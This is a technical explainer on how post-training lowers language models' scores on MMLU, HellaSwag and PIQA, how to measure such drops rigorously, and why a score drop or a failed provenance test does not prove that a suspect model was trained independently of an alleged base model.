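# How post-training lowers general benchmark scores and hides which base model a suspect came from

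## Base models, post-training, benchmarks and tests of origin

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Its abilities depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Few developers can afford to train a strong model from scratch, so many take one released by somebody else and train it further. The released model is the *base model*, and any model made from it by further training, compression or blending is a *derived model*. Licences often restrict what others may do with a base model, and derived models can inherit its security flaws, so both owners and auditors have reasons to ask about a model's origin.

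*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a typical dispute. Company A releases a model under a restrictive licence. Startup B downloads it, trains it a little more, and presents the result as a model it trained from scratch. Suppose A then runs a *provenance test*, a procedure that decides whether a suspect model comes from a given base, and finds no match. A also runs some standard benchmarks, and B's model scores fifteen points below A's. B would like to use both results as proof that its model is independent, since it answers differently from A's and scores lower.

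Further training can lower benchmark scores and also wipe out the resemblance that a provenance test looks for, so a low score and a failed match don't show that B trained its model from scratch. Nikolić and colleagues list heavy retraining among the causes of missed matches. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the derived models its test missed tended to have lost a good deal of general accuracy. But a weaker model trained from scratch would produce the same two results, so A needs some way to tell the two cases apart.

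In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without naming its base. Within hours, VentureBeat reported, a developer routed the editor's traffic through a local proxy and found a model identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The leaked identifier exposed the base without any comparison of outputs. Cursor confirmed the finding. The company had a commercial licence through a partner, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), and a co-founder called not naming the base "a miss".

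### How one model becomes another

*Pretraining* is the first and most expensive stage. The developer trains the network on a vast body of text, adjusting its weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). Meta reportedly used two clusters of 24,000 graphics processors each for Llama 3. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

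*Post-training is* any training after pretraining. In *instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good responses. *Preference optimisation* uses pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Continued training on a domain* uses the pretraining method on narrower data, such as code or medical text.

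Developers combine these freely. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) lists several models that are openly declared to be derived from others, including BTL-3 and Cisco's Antares 1B. Antares 1B starts from an IBM Granite model of about a billion weights and adds supervised tuning and reinforcement learning for cybersecurity work. BTL-3 is a *low-rank adapter* for a Qwen model, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small extra matrices whose product is added to them.

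Composer 2 is at the heavy end. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining of the 1.04-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a mix made up mostly of code, then a short supervised phase on coding tasks, then large-scale reinforcement learning that updated the full set of weights. The reinforcement learning includes a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

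$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is normally the model in training and $p$ a reference copy, so the penalty discourages the model from moving far from the reference. The reference is usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. In that case, the penalty does not keep Composer 2 near Kimi K2.5, because continued pretraining had already moved it away.

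Nikolić and colleagues build their test on the observation that post-training usually changes a model only a little, and they expect it to take orders of magnitude less computation than pretraining. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice-president as saying that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model. If that is right, Composer 2 contradicts the second expectation, and good results on lightly tuned hobby models don't establish that the test is reliable for a suspect like Composer 2.

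Two operations that take less computation also produce derived models. *Quantisation* stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on smaller hardware. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, often with no further training. In June 2026, a team called Nex-AGI accused the Rio de Janeiro city government's IT company of releasing a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as its own model. The company apologised and said it had uploaded a merged comparison version by mistake, according to Eastmoney's *全球AI“黑马神话”一夜反转 被指套壳阿里千问* (2026).

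"Base" is a relative term in this report. A base may be a model that has only been pretrained or one that has already been tuned for chat. One of the five bases in the experiments of Hu and colleagues is a small DeepSeek model that DeepSeek built on a Qwen model. A model trained from scratch on another model's text does not count as derived from that model, even if the two write alike.

### MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA

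General benchmarks are fixed sets of questions meant to measure broad ability rather than skill at one job. Hu and colleagues used three multiple-choice benchmarks to examine the suspects that their test had missed.

MMLU, the benchmark introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from practice exams and similar free sources. One easy question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100, with the options 75, 76 (the correct answer), 22 and 23. The prompt may open with up to five solved examples from the same subject and ends with "Answer:". The tester then counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice.

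HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In one item, a bearded man talks to the camera and makes faces. The right ending has him pick up a razor and start shaving, while a wrong one has him eating on a ladder. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) generated the wrong endings with a language model and kept those that another model misclassified as real, repeatedly replacing the ones that were easy to detect. People then removed any wrong endings that sounded realistic. The final questions were trivial for humans but hard for the models of the day, the best of which scored 47.3%.

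PIQA tests physical common sense. Each item gives a goal and two proposed solutions, which may differ by a single word. For example, to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle, the correct solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, which creates suction. The incorrect solution is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. For *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to write a correct solution and then a subtly incorrect version of it.

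| Benchmark | Options per question | Score from guessing | Human score | Questions for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | about 89.8% (estimate for experts) | 14,079 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 95.6% | 10,000 validation, 10,000 test |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 94.9% | about 2,000 validation, 3,000 test |

Guessing sets a practical floor on scores, so the meaning of a drop depends on how far above that floor the model started. A model that falls from 80% to 55% on PIQA, where guessing scores 50%, has lost 25 of its 30 points above chance. A fall from 75% to 50% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, is also 25 points but only half of the model's lead over chance. A model that starts near the floor has little room to fall. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 26.0% on MMLU in 2020, so damage to the model would hardly have shown up there.

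All three sets are old, and the strongest models of 2026 have largely saturated them, scoring so close to the maximum that the remaining differences are partly due to noise and faulty answer keys. Developers of leading models now compete on harder tests. The old sets are still useful for comparing a small open model with its base. Hu and colleagues used bases of 135 million to 8 billion parameters in their main experiments, and the scores of models that size have plenty of room to rise or fall. The sets also take little compute to run and need no human or model to grade the answers. The tester can read the choice straight from the model's probabilities, so even a base that has never learned to follow instructions can be tested.

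A specialised model's maker may have little reason to publish general benchmark scores. The headline results in Cursor's report, for example, are all for software engineering. The tester will often have to run the general benchmarks on both models, which at least ensures identical conditions. A developer can train on a benchmark's questions, by accident or on purpose, and then the score no longer measures general ability.

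### What a provenance test decides, and how it goes wrong

A provenance test compares the suspect with a *fingerprint* of the base, a set of features that a derived model should share and an unrelated one should not. The features might be the next words that the base picks on a few hundred unusual prompts, or patterns in its weights. Even unrelated models share some features by coincidence, because developers train on overlapping text. Testers therefore also measure *control models*, which they know to be unrelated to the base, and check whether the suspect matches the base more closely than the controls do.

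A test of origin can flag a model that was not derived from the base, which is a *false positive*, or fail to flag one that was, which is a *missed detection* or false negative. Researchers summarise a test by its *true positive rate*, the share of derived models that it flags, and its *false positive rate*, the share of unrelated models that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a test. When Hu and colleagues tried a stripped-down version of their fingerprint on Llama-3-8B, it flagged 98.9% of the derived models but also 86.3% of the unrelated ones, so a test that always answered "match" would do about as well.

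For a firm with a "no match" result, the first figure to look up is the test's true positive rate, because the shortfall from 100% is the share of derived models the test misses. Nikolić and colleagues report finding 80 to 90% of derivations across more than 600 models. Their test therefore missed 10 to 20%, even though nobody in the study was trying to hide a model's origin.

A missed detection leaves a licence unenforced or a flawed model in service. A false positive can start a lawsuit or force a team to retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it. On 1 January 2026, the head of another startup accused the Korean company Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. Digital Today reported that others in the field found the argument unpersuasive. On 2 January, according to KoreaTechDesk, Upstage held a public session and showed its training logs and checkpoints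 (saved copies of the model from earlier in training). An accused developer can settle the matter this way if it kept the records and is willing to share them, but an outside tester usually has only the model.

How much of the model the tester can see varies, and the field sorts it into three levels:

- *White-box access* means the weights themselves, as when the suspect is available for download.
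- *Gray-box access* means generated text plus the probabilities of tokens, which some commercial interfaces return for the top 20 candidates or so.
- *Black-box access* means generated text only.

The owner of a base model normally has white-box access to its own model but less access to the suspect, which mostly means more work and more noise. A tester who can't see the suspect's output probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times. Hu and colleagues needed about 14 seconds to check 300 prompts with gray-box access, and about 28 minutes with black-box access, at 100 queries per prompt. Some products limit access further. Cursor's editor, for example, adds a system message, tool descriptions and recent file information to whatever the user types, so an outsider doesn't control the full input.

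In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovered traces of several models' initial values from their published weights and matched them to a generation of chips. The traces had survived all of training, although they are evidence about hardware rather than about which base model a model came from.

### Lower scores, changed behaviour and changed weights

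People who argue about a suspect's origin often confuse three things. The *benchmark drop* is the base's accuracy minus the suspect's on the same questions, in percentage points. *Behavioural drift* is any change in the model's outputs or their probabilities, whether or not it affects a benchmark score. *Weight change* is the numerical difference between the base's parameters and the suspect's. Long training often increases all three, but each can occur with little or none of another.

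A model's weights can change while its behaviour stays nearly the same. Anyone can reorder the internal units of a layer and rearrange the connected weights to match. The outputs stay the same, up to rounding, but the two models look different in a naive entry-by-entry comparison of their weights. Quantisation is a milder case because it changes nearly every weight slightly and leaves the answers mostly unchanged.

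Behaviour can also change while scores stay the same. Suppose a base model answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly, and post-training makes 80 of those answers wrong and corrects 80 others. The score is still 650, but 160 answers have changed between right and wrong. Scores can even rise as training moves a model away from its starting point. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a further stage of reinforcement learning, on problems composed from simpler maths problems, added 5.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

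A benchmark score can also fall for reasons that barely affect a fingerprint. A model tuned to open every reply with a polite sentence may do badly on an exam that scores only the first token, even though it has lost no knowledge. The fingerprint of Hu and colleagues also uses the first token, but it tests which of two arbitrary words, such as "cat" and "dog", the model rates as more likely after a specially optimised prompt. This preference need not flip when an MMLU answer does, or stay the same when the MMLU score does. Company A's fifteen-point drop and its "no match" result therefore measure different kinds of change, and only experiments can show how closely the two go together in real derived models.

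## Measuring how far the scores have fallen

Company A's fifteen-point drop is meaningful only if A measured both models the same way. Subtracting one published score from another rarely guarantees that. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on a public leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's description of the model. Both testers put 25 solved examples in the prompt, but they turned the model's probabilities into answers differently. Someone who took the base model's score from Meta and measured the suspect by the leaderboard's method would find an 18-point drop even if the suspect were an exact copy of the base.

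### Running both models alike

It is safer to run both models afresh, in this order:

1. Fix the questions. The usual choices are MMLU's test set (14,042 questions in the version Gu and colleagues use, slightly fewer than in the original paper) and the validation sets of HellaSwag (10,042) and PIQA (1,838), whose test answers are not public.
2. Use one version of one evaluation program for both models.
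3. Put the same solved examples in every prompt, in the same order.
4. Give each model the input format it expects. For a chat model that normally means its *chat template*, a fixed wrapping of system, user and assistant markers. A model that has only been pretrained expects plain text.
5. Apply the same scoring rule to both.
6. Save the answer to every question as well as the total.

A model's score depends on the evaluation program, even when the questions are the same. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports MMLU scores of 63.7%, 48.8% and 63.6% for LLaMA-65B under three programs that used the same questions and the same five solved examples. The program that produced the 48.8% score rated the full text of each option, while the other two used only the option's letter.

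The order of the examples can matter more than their number. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders and got MMLU scores from 35.8% to 69.8% on the same 1,000 questions. This was a single sweep on one model, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is, but it is reason enough to copy the examples exactly, including their order.

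### How the scoring rule and the template move a score

Evaluation programs read a multiple-choice answer from a model in two main ways without asking it to write anything. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls them lettered and cloze scoring. *Lettered* scoring is the usual method for MMLU, in which the program picks the most probable letter. In *cloze* scoring, the program attaches each option to the question separately and compares the probabilities of the options' own words. Longer options tend to have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so testers often divide by length:

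$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{\ln P(a\mid q)}{\text{number of characters in }a}$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a$ is an option. Gu and colleagues recommend this version of cloze scoring for all three benchmarks. They keep cloze scoring for smaller base models, which often cannot yet answer by choosing a letter. Instruction tuning may teach a model to do this, which can raise its lettered score without any gain in knowledge.

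The alternative is to extract the answer from a reply the model writes. No fixed correction converts scores from one method to the other. On a cybersecurity test, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by token probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, respectively.

Verma documented what happens when the template and the scoring rule don't fit together. The weights and the 1,000 MMLU questions stayed the same throughout, and the model was recorded as Qwen3-14B:

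| Prompt | How the program found the answer | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | Extracted from the written reply | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five examples | Extracted from the written reply | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five examples | Probabilities of the options | 75.8% |
| Chat template | Probabilities of the letters at the first position of the reply | 21.1% |

The first three settings agree within two points. In the last one, the program checked for an answer letter at a position where the model was not reliably about to write one. Blind guessing would score about 25%, so a result of 21.1% should by itself make a tester suspicious. The same mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. A tester who checked the settings on Mistral and then used them on Qwen would have wrongly reported that Qwen's score had collapsed.

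Leaving out the chat template is sometimes better, even for a chat model. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the template lowered accuracy on all six models tested.

This makes step 4 awkward when the base is a plain pretrained model and the suspect is a chat model, because the two need different prompt formats. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models a few solved examples and gave instruction-tuned models a direct request in their chat template. When they instead used the chat template without examples on the pretrained models, including ones further trained on code or maths, the models appeared to have lost a lot of knowledge. Much of this apparent loss disappeared once examples showed the models how to answer. A sensible tester runs each model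 with and without a template wherever both are possible, then compares the best valid setting of each. If the drop appears in only one setting, format is the likely cause.

When a benchmark requires written answers, two more settings can lower a model's score without any loss of ability. One is the limit on reply length. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Verma measured Qwen3-8B at 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. At the lower limit, 59.2% of replies were cut off. A suspect that has learned to reason at length can need a far higher limit than its base. The other setting is the rule for extracting the answer from the reply. Three plausible rules applied to the same saved replies gave scores of 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%.

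The tester should therefore report, for both models, how many replies hit the limit and how many had no readable answer. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports that 0% of answers were unreadable both before and after training, so unreadable answers can't explain any change in score. For MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, the tester can avoid both problems by scoring the models on the probabilities they assign to the answer options, if those probabilities are available.

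### Sampling error

Even under identical conditions, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of questions. At 80% accuracy on PIQA this is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/1838}$, or 0.93 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the score is 80% give or take 1.8 points.

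If the tester has only the totals, the standard errors of the two scores combine as $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$, giving the drop an error of about 1.3 points on PIQA. But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A *paired* comparison takes the difference between the models on each question, so the shared difficulty cancels out.

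Suppose that the base scores 80% on PIQA and the suspect 78%. The totals alone give a drop of 2 points with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.6, which could be nothing. Now suppose the saved answers show that 5% of questions went from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Only these questions contribute to the difference, and the standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.05+0.03-0.02^2}{1838}}\approx 0.66\text{ points}$$

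The interval narrows to between 0.7 and 3.3 points, and the drop is very unlikely to be due to which questions happened to be in the test. The tester only has to keep the answers to get this extra precision.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found a useful rule of thumb: on many tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. Closely related models can do better still. Miller also gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. Combining the two gives these figures for models near 80%:

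| Questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a drop, from totals only | Smallest drop a paired test usually detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, 1,838 | 0.93 points | 1.32 points | 2.6 points |
| HellaSwag, 10,042 | 0.40 points | 0.56 points | 1.1 points |
| MMLU, 14,042 | 0.34 points | 0.48 points | 0.9 points |
| A sample of 1,000 | 1.26 points | 1.79 points | 3.5 points |

The last row matters because many testers save time by running only 1,000 questions. Verma found that a quantised Qwen3-14B scored 0.7 points lower than the original on 1,000 MMLU questions, but that is a difference of seven answers, too few to establish a drop on a test of that size. A fifteen-point drop is too large for sampling error to matter on any of these sets, and the settings are the greater concern.

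These figures are best cases. Questions that share a passage or source are not independent, and accounting for this tripled the standard error in one of Miller's examples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found typical reported standard errors to be 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

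Written answers add noise, because a model that samples its words can answer the same question differently on each run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model on maths tests, with the largest on a set of only 30 problems. Scores on the large sets here will vary much less. The tester should still run each model several times and compare the base model's runs with each other, since any difference between them is noise.

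### Points, per cent and the floor

A fall from 80% to 70% is a drop of 10 percentage points, or 12.5% of the original score. People mix the two up easily. The Hugging Face post calls the gap between 63.7% and 48.8% a "30% difference". The gap is 14.9 points, which is 30% of the lower score but 23% of the higher one.

Point drops can also be misleading when scores are close to chance. *Contextual Utility of Quantization Moves in Extreme Low-Bit LLMs* (2026) includes a harsh quantisation of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 36.2% to 26.3%, which erased nearly nine tenths of the 11.2 points it had scored above chance. Its HellaSwag score fell by just 1.5 points, from 27.3% to 25.8%, because it was already close to chance.

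That HellaSwag result came from lettered scoring, which small models handle badly. If the base model scores near 25%, the tester should try cloze scoring before interpreting a small drop. If the base model still scores near chance, the benchmark can't show whether post-training damaged the model.

### Forgetting and backward transfer

The saved answers also show what lies behind the drop. For each question, the base is right or wrong and so is the suspect, which makes four cases. Harmon and colleagues define *forgetting*, $F$, as the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, and *backward transfer*, $BT$, as the share that went from wrong to right. Questions that both models got right count towards both scores and cancel out, so

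$$d=F-BT$$

where $d$ is the benchmark drop.

*Synthesis by Design* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2-7B on 39,000 maths problems with worked solutions. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 46.2% to 39.7%, a drop of 6.5 points. The paper also reports that the model's answers changed from right to wrong on 9.1% of the problems, about a fifth of those it used to solve. Backward transfer, the share of problems that changed from wrong to right, must then have been 9.1 − 6.5 = 2.6%.

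On the easier GSM8K, the same training raised the score from 67.55% to 78.01%, but 2.5% of the answers went from right to wrong. Backward transfer, the share that went from wrong to right, was therefore about 13%. Altogether, about 15.5% of GSM8K answers changed between right and wrong, compared with 11.7% on MATH, where the score did not rise.

Xu and colleagues note that the share of lost answers ($F$, 9.1%) exceeds the drop in score ($d$, 6.5 points), and take this as support for their view that the model forgot what it knew. But $F=d+BT$, so $F$ can never be smaller than $d$, whatever the cause. Lost answers alone can't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has merely stopped expressing it, and Harmon and colleagues give the same warning about their own measure.

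### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some of the base's right answers are lucky guesses, and losing one of those isn't forgetting. Harmon and colleagues correct for this with a simple model: on each question, the language model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. Wrong guesses then outnumber lucky ones by $k-1$ to 1, so at accuracy $a$ the share of lucky answers is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. They multiply the lucky share before post-training by the error rate after it, and subtract the product from $F$:

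$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

In the paper's example, accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10%. The share of questions answered correctly by luck before training is 0.2/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%, so corrected forgetting is 8%. The paper gives about 6%, which doesn't follow from the formula. Anyone comparing results with the paper's should compute corrected forgetting from the formula.

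The formula for backward transfer subtracts the same amount, so the correction normally doesn't change the net drop. It only changes how much movement in each direction counts as real.

The correction's weak point is its assumption that guesses before and after post-training are independent. Suppose an unchanged model that scores 80% takes a four-option test twice and guesses afresh each time. It answers 73.3% of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the other 26.7%. A guess is right the first time and wrong the second with probability 1/4 × 3/4, so 5% of all answers go from right to wrong by chance. The formula allows for only 1.3%, because it applies the overall error rate of 20% to guessed questions, on which the error rate is 75%.

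If the tester reads option probabilities instead, an unchanged model gives the same answers both times, so 1.3% is too high. A derived model scored this way may well change few answers too, because it inherits its base's leanings along with its knowledge. Those leanings aren't random. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models tend to pick wrong options that are popular.

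The quantisation experiments provide a check on this correction. *Contextual Utility of Quantization Moves in Extreme Low-Bit LLMs* compared two versions of Qwen3-4B that each got 5,990 of the 10,042 HellaSwag questions right. Between them, 182 answers went from right to wrong and 182 from wrong to right, or 1.8% each way. At that accuracy, the formula predicts that luck alone would change about 545 answers each way, or 5.4%, so its assumption of independent guessing clearly doesn't hold for these two models. The correction would cut both figures to zero and hide all 364 changes.

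Harmon and colleagues tested their correction by repeating the runs with different random seeds and counting only the questions on which two runs agreed. The two measures of forgetting were highly correlated across benchmarks. However, their models wrote out sampled answers, so guesses varied from run to run. A high correlation also supports the ranking of models more than the exact percentages. For a single base and suspect, the raw $F$ and $BT$ are safer to report. If the answers are sampled, the changes between two runs of the base show how much of each is noise.

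### What a drop says about similarity

A benchmark drop puts a limit on how alike two models can be on that benchmark. A question that went from right to wrong must have received two different answers, and so must one that went from wrong to right. The share of questions on which the models give the same answer is therefore at most

$$1-F-BT\;=\;1-d-2\,BT\;\le\;1-d$$

With a drop of fifteen points, Company A's model and startup B's can agree on at most 85% of the questions. The saved answers usually give a lower limit. For Qwen-2-7B on MATH, the 6.5-point drop limits agreement to 93.5%, but the counts of changed answers lower the limit to 88.3%.

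Actual agreement can be even lower, because two models can both answer a question wrong but choose different options. PIQA questions have only two options, so two wrong answers are always the same and agreement is exactly $1-F-BT$. On MMLU and HellaSwag, the tester has to compare the chosen options directly.

Even when the score doesn't drop, many answers may differ. The two versions of Qwen3-4B had identical HellaSwag scores but differed on at least 364 questions. In principle, two models that each score 60% could share as few as 20% of their answers. A suspect that scores the same as the base may therefore be a near-copy or an unrelated model of similar ability.

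A large drop doesn't distinguish these cases either. If Wang's rule of thumb holds, two typical models that both score 80% differ in correctness on about 16% of questions, partly because of noise in sampled answers. A derived model that scores fifteen points below its base differs from it on at least 15%, so judged by right and wrong answers alone, it may look no closer to its base than an unrelated model would. That 15% minimum applies only to the benchmark's questions. A fingerprint uses other prompts, on which the two models may agree more or less often.

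## Judging whether a drop is large

Most prominent derived models lose little on general benchmarks, and many gain. Harmon and colleagues ran the largest comparison, testing nearly 30 published models against the models they came from. In their 31 before-and-after comparisons, 17 derived models scored higher than their base when averaged over all the tests, 6 lost less than two percentage points, 4 lost between two and eight, and 4 lost more than eight. Those last four were all trained on maths or code.

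Company A's fifteen-point drop would be near the extreme of that group. Only one of the 31 models lost more.

### What the published models lost

The tests covered about 100 sub-benchmarks, including MMLU's subjects, HellaSwag and PIQA. The paper calls forgetting "moderate" at 15 ± 5%, so under 10% is low and over 20% is high. These bands apply to forgetting after correcting for lucky guesses, not to the drop in score. The changes in score below are backward transfer minus forgetting, and the correction normally doesn't affect that difference.

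*Further pretraining on a domain* usually lowers scores a little. Four Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, showed forgetting on 6.4% to 8.0% of the questions and scored 1.3 to 3.8 points below their base models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math showed forgetting on 12.9% and lost 6.6 points. It lost 18.4 points on the MMLU subjects that the paper groups as liberal arts, such as law, history and psychology. A tester who samples only some of MMLU's subjects could therefore report a far larger or smaller drop for the same model.

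*Instruction tuning* of a general pretrained model usually raises its average score. Five such models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, forgot 6.7% to 10.8% of the questions but gained slightly more than they lost, so their averages rose by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Instruction tuning lowered the Coder models' averages by a further 0.3 to 5.6 points.

Losses can add up over several stages. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 1.7 points after training on code and 5.6 more after instruction tuning. The 32-billion version lost 2.1 points over the same two stages. The 7-billion version lost 6.6 points after training on maths and 14.7 more in the next stage, ending about 21 points below the original Qwen2.5. A tester often doesn't know how many stages separate a suspect from its alleged base, and a drop that looks extreme for one stage may be less extreme for two.

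*Reasoning training*, in which a model learns to work through a problem in writing before it answers, produced both the largest gains and the largest losses. Starting from pretrained models, QwQ-32B and three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 gained 4.0 to 6.1 points. The exception was the final maths model just mentioned, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. When the starting point was already a chat model, the amount and breadth of the data mattered more:

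- Five models trained on small sets of worked solutions (the s1.1 and LIMO models) gained 1.4 to 3.6 points.
- Three OpenThinker models, trained on large and fairly broad sets, ranged from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 2.4.
- Two Nemotron models, trained on a large set of coding problems, lost 9.1 and 11.0 points.

Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from a decentralised reinforcement-learning project, hardly moved. It forgot 1.3% and gained 1.4%.

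Harmon and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the results of large-scale reasoning training, though models trained on a mix of subjects tended to forget less.

### One base, three outcomes

The descendants of a single base can end up very far apart. Three of the models in the study come from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's own Instruct version is one. R1-Distill-Llama learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and OpenMath2 learned from a very large set of maths problems. (The paper files OpenMath2 under models trained from a chat model, but the "before" scores in its table are those of the pretrained Llama.) The table gives the change in points:

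| Group of tests | Instruct | R1-Distill | OpenMath2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | +0.6 | +6.1 | −24.6 |
| Common sense (PIQA and CommonsenseQA) | +4.3 | +4.5 | −22.8 |
| MMLU liberal arts | +2.2 | +0.9 | −29.2 |
| Maths, mostly multiple choice | +12.0 | +31.7 | −10.2 |
| Maths, written answers | +10.2 | +48.6 | +12.7 |
| Culture | −21.4 | −26.2 | −49.4 |

The Instruct model's average barely changed, but its maths score rose by 12 points and its culture score fell by 21. Across the study, maths generally gained the most, while culture and general knowledge lost the most. The culture group contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so its score is a narrow measure of culture. The general-knowledge group mixes object counting and reading comprehension with two sections of MMLU.

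OpenMath2 got better at maths questions when it wrote out its answers, but worse when the questions were multiple-choice. If it had simply lost its ability in maths, it would have got worse at both, so its 24.6-point drop probably isn't all due to lost knowledge.

The test setup also favours the tuned models. On MMLU, the pretrained models answered directly, while the tuned models could reason in writing first. Some of the gains in the table will come from that reasoning, so a tester who reads answers from letter probabilities, which allow no reasoning, should expect smaller gains and perhaps some losses.

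### Model size and weight change

Larger models forget somewhat less when the family and training recipe stay the same. In the s1.1 models, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. For instruction tuning of Qwen2.5, it fell only from 8.5% at 3 billion to 6.7% at 32 billion. The Coder models show hardly any trend, with forgetting at 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% from smallest to largest. These differences are too small for size alone to explain a fifteen-point drop.

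The distance the weights have moved is no better a guide. Harmon and colleagues divided the size of the weight change by the size of the original weights for four models. OpenThinker 7B's weights changed by 1.8%, and the model lost 4.9 points. OpenThinker3 7B's weights changed by just over 20%, and it gained 1.3 points. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's weights changed by 87%, but it lost only 1.4 points. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the Coder result shows that a small benchmark drop doesn't guarantee similar weights.

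Merging two models that are so far apart can itself lower scores. Merging the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with its Coder version in four different ways produced models that scored 1.3 to 9.9 points below one of the two originals.

### Instruction tuning against preference optimisation

The published models differ in their data and their makers' skill as well as their methods, so they are a poor basis for comparing methods. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained the models themselves. They took seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained each on legal or medical data mixed with general data. One version received instruction tuning on 60,000 examples, another received preference optimisation on 126,000 pairs of responses, and a third received both in turn. They then tested the trained models on 28 benchmarks.

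CapTrack reports changes as a percentage of the original score, not in points. Its five bands of severity look like this when converted to points for a base that scored 60%:

| Band | Loss relative to the base's score | Loss in points from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 1% | under 0.6 |
| Minor | 1% to 5% | 0.6 to 3 |
| Moderate | 5% to 10% | 3 to 6 |
| Major | 10% to 20% | 6 to 12 |
| Catastrophic | over 20% | over 12 |

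On this scale a fifteen-point drop is catastrophic for any base that scored below 75%.

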